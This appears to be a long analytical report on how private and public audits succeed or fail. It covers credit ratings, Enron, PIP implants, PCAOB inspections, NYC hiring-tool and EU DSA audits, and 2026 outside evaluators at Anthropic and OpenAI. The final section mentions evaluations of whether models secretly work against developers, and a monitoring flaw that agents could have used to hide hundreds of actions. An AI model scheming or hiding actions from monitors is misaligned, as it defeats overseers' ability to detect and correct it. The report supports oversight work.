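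Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, identify several conditions under which factory codes of conduct and monitoring are more likely to coincide with real improvement.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate them. The agencies' income from issuers approached $5 billion in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*. An agency that applied stricter criteria than its rivals risked losing the deal, as models of auditor shopping predict.

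Emails collected for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing on the agencies, show employees responding to that risk. In August 2004, an S&P employee arranged a meeting about adjusting the criteria for one type of security "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". The following March, another wrote that S&P could have released a new version of its model months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" the figures for riskier loans "to preserve market share".

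The threat of issuers leaving could work even if few left. In December 2003, a Moody's team that rated complex securities had a 96% market share, one percentage point above its target.

Some of the errors came from haste. In a May 2006 email, a Moody's employee worried that the agency could not give complicated deals the attention they deserved, and that a bank was taking advantage of the "light" review. Investigators picked emails like this one to illustrate problems, so they do not show how common such exchanges were. At least one S&P employee warned at the time that bending the criteria to win deals put the whole business at risk.

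According to the subcommittee's later report, also called *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 had cut many from AAA, the safest rating, to junk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that banks could not have sold the securities without the agencies' approval (reproduced in Calculated Risk, 2011).

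A downgrade does not prove that the agency knew its original rating was wrong. Many analysts expected the housing market to hold up. Issuers had also been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a failure on this scale, so issuer payment cannot be the whole explanation. The subcommittee adds that the law required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, which increased the pressure for high ratings. It also says that a statute barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from overseeing the agencies' rating models. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010).

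### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it advice. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron was using partnerships run by its own finance executives to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. After the scheme came to light, a special committee of Enron's board investigated. The committee's Powers report (2002) put Andersen's fees for advice on some of these partnerships at $5.7 million and concluded that the firm had failed in its professional duties as auditor.

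Because of the extra work, Andersen could have lost consulting fees as well as the audit if it reported honestly, and criticising the partnerships would have meant criticising its own advice. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and kept it. By the end of that year, Enron had lowered its reported profits for several past years and gone bankrupt.

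The committee was part of Enron's board, which had its own reasons to blame the auditor. One case also cannot show that consulting fees corrupt audits in general, and broader studies from the same period had mixed results. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned large fees for other services were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that the clients of such auditors were more likely to manipulate reported profits.

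After its auditing failure, Andersen lost its clients and collapsed. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left. He contrasts Andersen's collapse with the $745,000 fine for an accounting firm that had audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### An implant maker that knew when inspectors were coming

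The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required an approved private body to check the company's quality system, and let the manufacturer choose and pay that body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the auditor visited the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the gel it had declared. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

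PIP deliberately deceived its auditor, and TÜV Rheinland always maintained that it had followed the rules. The court held that the law then in force did not generally require such auditors to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act if they had evidence of a problem. National courts later disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

The minimum required of the auditor was therefore too low to expose a determined fraud. Punishing auditors for false statements would have done little, because the auditor could meet the law's general requirements without ever looking at an implant. The European Union later raised the minimum, and auditors of medical device makers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

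Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine US audit regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the evidence is sensitive and checking is expensive. In aviation, for example, officials help design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence while officials supervise them.

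### Inspecting the auditors after 2002

Enron's collapse helped persuade the US Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Until then, American audit firms had largely reviewed one another. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects samples of firms' audits of listed companies. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor. Because so much changed at once, a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of the inspections.

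*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes a better comparison, using auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, kept PCAOB inspectors out, while others let them in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Countries that refused inspectors may have changed in other ways over the same years, but the result fits the Gujarat finding that auditors are more honest when someone may check their work.

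The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times. This allowed Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, to compare companies whose auditors had come under inspection with companies whose auditors had not. Once inspections began, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses. Investors evidently trusted the accounts more, which is encouraging, but their trust is not a direct measure of accuracy.

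Some of the improvement probably came from weak auditors leaving. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the act. These firms had worse records than those that stayed, and the auditors who took over their clients were more likely to issue warnings.

Inspection has not made careless auditing rare. For 2023, the PCAOB's staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they inspected, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the figure suggests.

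Auditors can also find out in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and its staff reviewed and revised some of the paperwork beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A regulator that checks the work of AI auditors would also need to keep its inspection plans secret, which is hard when experts move frequently between the regulator, the auditors and the developers.

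### Paper mills that stayed well below the limit

Companies sometimes do better than the law requires. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, tracked water pollution from 251 large American pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the oxygen-depleting organic waste and about 30% of the solid particles that their permits allowed. Only about 1% of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

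When a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their pollution over the following year, by about 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids. Even mills well below their pollution limits, which seemed to have nothing to fear from a fine, reduced their discharges, although dirtier mills tended to respond more.

Shimshack and Ward explain this partly by chance. Mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light, so a mill cannot fully control what it discharges in a given month. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that normally discharged less than half of their limit. After a fine elsewhere in the state, managers are reminded that the regulator is serious, and they widen their safety margin. As this explanation predicts, mills with a higher risk of accidental organic waste violations responded more strongly.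 A developer in the earlier model keeps the same kind of margin as insurance when its safety test is slightly noisy.

The same treatment removes both organic waste and solids, so a mill worried about organic waste will also reduce solids. Chance fluctuations in the solids themselves did not explain why mills cut them.

This account covers changes in pollution after fines. Shimshack and Ward do not claim to explain why the mills were so far below their limits in the first place. Other researchers have suggested pressure from customers or local communities, or equipment bought in anticipation of stricter limits.

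The study compared each mill with itself over time, but states did not issue fines at random, and other things in a state could have changed around the time of a fine. The mills also measured and reported their own pollution. Filing false reports could lead to prison, and the figures did not change noticeably when government inspectors were present, which makes widespread lying less likely.

The mills are evidence of how companies respond to enforcement, but not of how well auditors work, because no private auditor was involved. The mills also had a reason to leave a margin, since each reported a number every month and could be fined even for breaking the limit by accident. An AI developer whose auditor only confirms that it ran a required test faces no such risk from an unlucky result, so it lacks that reason.

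### Different failures, and how often they happen

The cases involve different kinds of failure, and some involve more than one.

| Case | What it mainly shows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | False passes | Nobody retested the cars |
| Factory audits | Weak effort or skill, made worse by who pays | Nobody knows the true number of violations |
| Credit ratings | False passes, with some weak effort | Many raters may have believed their ratings |
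| Enron | A false pass | One case cannot isolate the effect of consulting fees |
| PIP implants | A minimum set too low for the auditor, which permitted weak effort | The company also committed fraud |
| PCAOB inspections | Weak effort | Inspectors favour risky audits |
| Paper mills | Companies exceeding the legal minimum | Government enforcement and self-reported data |

The influence of competition and fees is clearest in the false passes. They matter less in the factory audits, where better training also raised the number of violations found, and they do not explain why European law let an auditor approve an implant maker for a decade without testing an implant. An AI audit law could pay auditors from a neutral fund and assign them at random, and still produce poor audits if it required too little of them.

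This evidence does not show how often private audits fail in general. Investigators looked into Enron, PIP and the rating agencies because a disaster had already happened. Suppose auditors examine 10,000 companies, make serious mistakes in 1% of cases, and a tenth of those mistakes end in scandal. An investigator who studies the ten scandals will find that the auditor failed every time, although 99% of the audits were sound. Researchers also tend to study industries where they already suspect a problem, so even the larger datasets, such as the New York tests, may make private auditing look worse than it usually is.

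A lack of known audit failures in an industry is only weak evidence that its auditors are reliable, because a false pass usually goes unnoticed unless something breaks. A mechanic's false pass on a vehicle test shows up if another garage repeats the test. If an auditor wrongly accepted that an AI model could not help someone build a weapon, the error might go uncorrected for years, because it would come to light only if somebody tried to use the model for that purpose.

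## Legally required audits of algorithms: New York hiring tools and large platforms in Europe

Two laws already require companies to have outside auditors examine their algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. These are the closest examples so far of compulsory outside audits of AI, although neither law is about AI catastrophes and a tool that ranks job applicants is far simpler than a frontier model. Companies have published enough audit reports under both laws for researchers to study.

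### What New York asks of employers

Local Law 144 passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. It applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

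In the main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate. If a tool recommends 30 of every 100 men for an interview and 21 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 21/30, or 0.7. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but need not examine anything else.

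Federal employment officials treat a ratio of 0.8 or below as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 imposes no obligations when an audit finds a disparity, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. The law requires the ratio to be calculated and posted online but sets no minimum level of fairness. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

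Employers can hire the auditor themselves. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear, including what counts as a covered tool and who counts as an independent auditor.

### Employers that published nothing

The law also leaves each employer to decide whether its software is covered. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance by having 155 student investigators look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

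The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools at all. Others may use one but have a manager review every recommendation, and conclude that the software does not "substantially" assist the decision. A few may have posted an audit that the students did not find, and some were probably violating the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which is why Wright and colleagues say that finding no audit cannot establish non-compliance.

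Other early counts are similar. Gaebler and colleagues, citing the Groves study, report 19 published audits in the first six months, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports around 20 employers with a published audit. By early November 2024 the number of public audits had grown to at least 116, which is still small for a city the size of New York.

Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from employers avoiding coverage, but the incentive to avoid it is strong. In the earlier model of a developer facing a pass mark, a company that found compliance too expensive had to stay out of the market. A New York employer can instead keep using its software and decide that the law does not apply. It then saves the auditor's fee and avoids publishing a ratio that might help a rejected candidate's lawyer. Better auditing cannot fix this form of minimum compliance, because these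 employers never commission an audit.

### The city's enforcement

An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt takes a risk only if the city is likely to notice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance checks. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

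AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that city staff examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. When the comptroller's team reviewed the same companies, it found at least 17 potential violations. The site is anonymous and undated, so these counts need checking against the comptroller's own report, and some of the potential violations may have a legitimate explanation.

If the counts are roughly right, the main weakness seems to be that inspectors seldom catch violations, rather than the size of the fine. At $1,500 a day, a single violation that lasted a year could cost almost $550,000, which is probably far more than a simple bias audit. But as in the inspection game, even a large fine deters little when the chance of being caught is low.

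The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI performs bias audits itself and would gain from tougher enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Local Law 144 has no such prohibition, so a New York employer breaks it only by skipping the audit, the summary or the notice.

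### What a published bias audit can miss

Employers that do publish an audit can still comply with the law by doing very little. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the law's gaps from an auditor's point of view. They work for Eticas, which sells both a cheap automated version of the New York audit and a more thorough one, so they have a commercial reason to find the legal minimum inadequate. But most of their points can be checked against the rules.

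New York's law does not require the applicants in an audit to be from New York or from the past year. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the population figures in some published audits that the data came from elsewhere. City rules require auditors to use records of the tool's real use if enough exist. Otherwise, auditors can use test data, but the rules give little guidance on how to create it. The rules also ban auditors from inferring a candidate's race or sex, so candidates who leave either blank are excluded from the calculations that use it.

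Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the 2020 census, women of two or more races made up 1.83% of New York's population and men of two or more races made up 1.57%. If applicants resembled the city, an auditor could exclude both groups, along with every Native American and Pacific Islander. Auditors defend these exclusions by arguing that such small numbers don't support meaningful statistics. This is reasonable for a single employer with a few hundred applicants, but the audit then doesn't measure how the tool treats some of the people the law is supposed to protect.

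The impact ratio is also a limited measure because it can depend heavily on the score an employer requires for selection. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. When they counted only applicants with a 5 as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. Counting everyone with at least a 4 reversed the pattern, and counting everyone with at least a 3 almost removed the difference. The estimates of these differences were imprecise.

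Even a precise ratio can't show whether a gap comes from the tool or from real differences between the applicants. To separate the two, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application that differed only in names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Across eight language models, versions with female names scored moderately higher than those with male names, and versions for minority applicants generally scored higher than those for white applicants. Other researchers have found gaps in the opposite direction with different models and jobs. Local Law 144 allows an auditor to run an experiment like this but doesn't require it, and an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to pay for one.

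Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that the software is only one stage of hiring. An audit of its rankings does not cover the rules that filter applicants beforehand or the interviews that follow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), in which practising auditors set out criteria for these audits, also argues that purely mathematical measures of bias are not enough.

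An employer complies with the law as written if it has an auditor compute the required ratios and does nothing more. This is proxy compliance, since the published number can be correct while the hiring process remains unfair. A false pass is harder to produce because the law sets no passing ratio, but a client could still supply misleading data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say auditors rely on what their clients give them. They propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

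The law's designers presumably hoped that publicity would put pressure on employers where penalties did not. But Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the Wright study by one of the organisations involved, says that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. Someone who needs a job is also unlikely to turn down an interview because of an employer's impact ratio.

In the city's defence, it was the first to try this. *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls specifying the definitions, standards and outputs for such an audit a "herculean task". A stricter law might also have produced fewer audits if it had given employers even more reason to decide they were exempt.

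### Europe's yearly audits

Under the DSA, the European Commission designates the services that must follow the strictest rules, so a platform such as YouTube can't exempt itself. These rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated.

Article 37 requires each listed company to choose and pay an independent auditor to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the act, from handling reports of illegal content to assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children's wellbeing. The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion, each of which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why. A company with deficiencies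 must publish a plan for dealing with them. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover for breaches of the act.

Cen and Alur mention one safeguard for independence, a rule that bars a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. A three-year limit in Gujarat did not stop auditors from inventing readings.

Before the first reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) predicted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would dominate the work and that their standard methods could crowd out more ambitious tests of algorithms. They were right about who would get the work. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 services or groups of services with first-round audits. Three large accounting firms handled 13 of them. EY had six, Deloitte four and KPMG three.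 FTI, a consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, which specializes in auditing algorithms, audited Wikimedia.

### How auditors checked the algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines what these audits involved, based on four first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports covered August 2023 to June 2024 and ran to about 180 pages in total. The paper focuses on three duties that are hard to verify without testing an algorithm.

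| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but did not report how much they changed | Confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Said the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission had an open case |
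| Don't target advertising using sensitive data such as health or religion | Noted that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

The auditors ran some tests as well as reviewing paperwork. EY changed YouTube's settings and looked at the results, and KPMG tested TikTok's keyword filter. But these checks mostly established that a control existed or worked on one occasion. Checking the filter would not reveal, for example, that an advertiser could avoid every forbidden keyword and still reach people with a particular illness by targeting users who watch videos about its symptoms.

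Accepting a stated age is an even weaker check, because the rule on minors is likely to miss a 13-year-old who claims to be 18. EY did record that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed no advertisements to users it had identified as minors, so Meta met the duty for children who gave their real age.

Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to the professional standard the auditors followed, which comes from financial and IT controls. Under it, auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, question managers, get confirmation from third parties and repeat some steps themselves. These methods suit a payment approval system that works the same way from month to month. But a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data, and engineers keep changing it, so a finding that was correct in March may be wrong by May.

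Relying on a platform's description of its own system is also risky. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who trusted the explanations would have been misled, but anyone running a few test accounts could see they were false. The researchers want DSA auditors to run such tests systematically, with simulated users whose behaviour the auditor controls.

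Their most troubling observation is that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something, while EY faced similar difficulties at YouTube and Meta, reported fewer doubts, and reached positive conclusions. If that pattern held generally, a platform choosing next year's auditor would have good reason to prefer one that does not report its doubts. But four reports by two firms are too few to show that this happens, and KPMG may have had less evidence.

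The study is also limited because Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe better tests. They could not check whether the auditors did the work they reported.

### Small samples

The sampling methods in the wider set of audits varied even more. EY usually tested 25 items from populations of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. For smaller populations, it tested 10%, with a minimum of five items.

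A random sample of 25 decisions will usually catch a control that fails often. If 10% of decisions are wrong, the sample will contain no errors only about 7% of the time. If 5% are wrong, that chance rises to 28%, and on a platform that makes millions of moderation decisions, 5% would be a very large number of mistakes. Errors may also be concentrated in one country or language. If a language accounts for 2% of decisions, a random sample of 25 will contain an average of 0.5 decisions in that language.

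EY may have drawn many such samples for different controls, which would catch more. Readers can't easily judge, because the reports don't make clear which characteristics EY was checking or which risks they related to, according to Sekwenz and colleagues. KPMG said it drew larger samples where the risk was higher, but gave less detail than EY. Deloitte combined statistical methods with its auditors' judgement but didn't explain when it used each. Its report on the fashion retailer Zalando mentions a test of 16 notices.

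The EU rules are vague, which gives the auditors a fair excuse. They require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and samples to be representative, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Terms such as "plain and intelligible language" have no agreed test, so platforms and auditors had to choose their own. Solarova and colleagues accept that very detailed standards could fit poorly as platforms change. These were also the first audits under the act, and later rounds may be better.

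### Looking for a false pass

A high rate of positive conclusions can't show whether the auditors were right. One way to check is to compare a platform's own disclosures with each other. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) did this for Instagram. In its third transparency report, Instagram reported terminating nearly 18 million accounts, but a public database where platforms must record their moderation decisions showed 12.6 million for the same period. For the next report, the database had the higher figure, 23.7 million compared with 18.5 million in the report.

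At least one set of figures is incomplete or counts something different. Instagram's reports refer to account "terminations" and the database to "restrictions", so differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The researchers say EY judged Meta's moderation arrangements largely adequate but noted that Instagram had no standard process for reconciling the two sources. If so, the auditor had seen the weakness, and the dispute is about how serious it is.

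There would be stronger evidence of a false pass if an auditor gave a platform a positive conclusion on a particular duty and the Commission later found that the platform had breached the same duty in the same period. In May 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the act's rules on advertising transparency. That doesn't by itself discredit KPMG's audit, because those rules are separate from the ban on targeting people with sensitive data, and a breach in one period is weak evidence that an audit of another period was wrong.

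KPMG withheld its opinion on the protection of minors, where the Commission already had a case open against TikTok. It may have been sensible for a private firm not to prejudge an official investigation. But the audit therefore omitted one of the subjects that most worried the Commission, and the Commission's eventual findings on it cannot be used to test KPMG's judgement.

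## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies in 2026

Large online platforms in Europe have to commission audits, but the frontier AI companies that let outside evaluators into their offices in 2026 did so voluntarily. They had made voluntary safety promises before. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, which promised to make their products safe before release, secure their models and earn public trust. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

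*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies on what they have publicly disclosed. Most outsiders have no other evidence, but a company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes little will score badly, while one that publishes a confident account of weak tests may score well. The commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company whose new model was slightly weaker than a rival's best had promised nothing about that model. The White House modified the definition of covered models when eight more companies signed that September.

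An evaluator inside the company can look at the tests directly. How much the public learns depends on what the company shows the evaluator and how much of that the evaluator can publish.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. The exclusion of model architecture could be important, since an evaluator may need to know something about how a model is built to judge whether the company can monitor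 the model's reasoning.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes more of the terms. Outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

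These terms are much better for the public than the ones METR accepted in the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked METR's review altogether. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR proposed its own terms for developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. If every evaluator insisted on the same terms, developers would gain less by shopping for an accommodating evaluator.

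METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

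The prospect of promotion could encourage a new evaluator to be agreeable, much as the hope of another contract can. METR's history is some evidence against this. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate and that it expected the company to revise its report. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

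In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), an NPR story. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement and some of the evaluators' statements at length.

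Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training. It will also provide the relevant data and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them.

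METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because an evaluator that reports mainly to the developer's own researchers does little to inform anyone outside the company.

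Apollo's four claims are narrow enough for readers to tell whether its reports reach a conclusion on each one. That would be much harder if Apollo had agreed to find out whether OpenAI was safe. But a serious problem outside the agreed subjects may go unexamined, and OpenAI helped choose those subjects.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

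The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo cannot get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. The rule is a reasonable way to keep rumours out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might embarrass it.

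OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

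Some of these terms are still better than those of a pilot OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The two researchers found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They found these flaws in three weeks, so even a restricted evaluation can be worth having. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

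In the table, OpenAI's terms on staff and redactions are those it agreed with Apollo.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees, from October | Four evaluators; Apollo has six people for four months |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | An agreed subject for each evaluator |
| Internal access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Resources chosen for each evaluation; no Slack, according to Von Arx |
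| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before others talk |
| Publishing what staff say | Subject to the general redaction rules | Only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
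| Payment to METR | None | None |

### What METR could tell the public in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a useful test of how much the public can learn from an evaluator with deep access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people work on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its main figures match those in the established press.

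Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the assessment was separate from the October agreement and began well before it, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had under the October agreement. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

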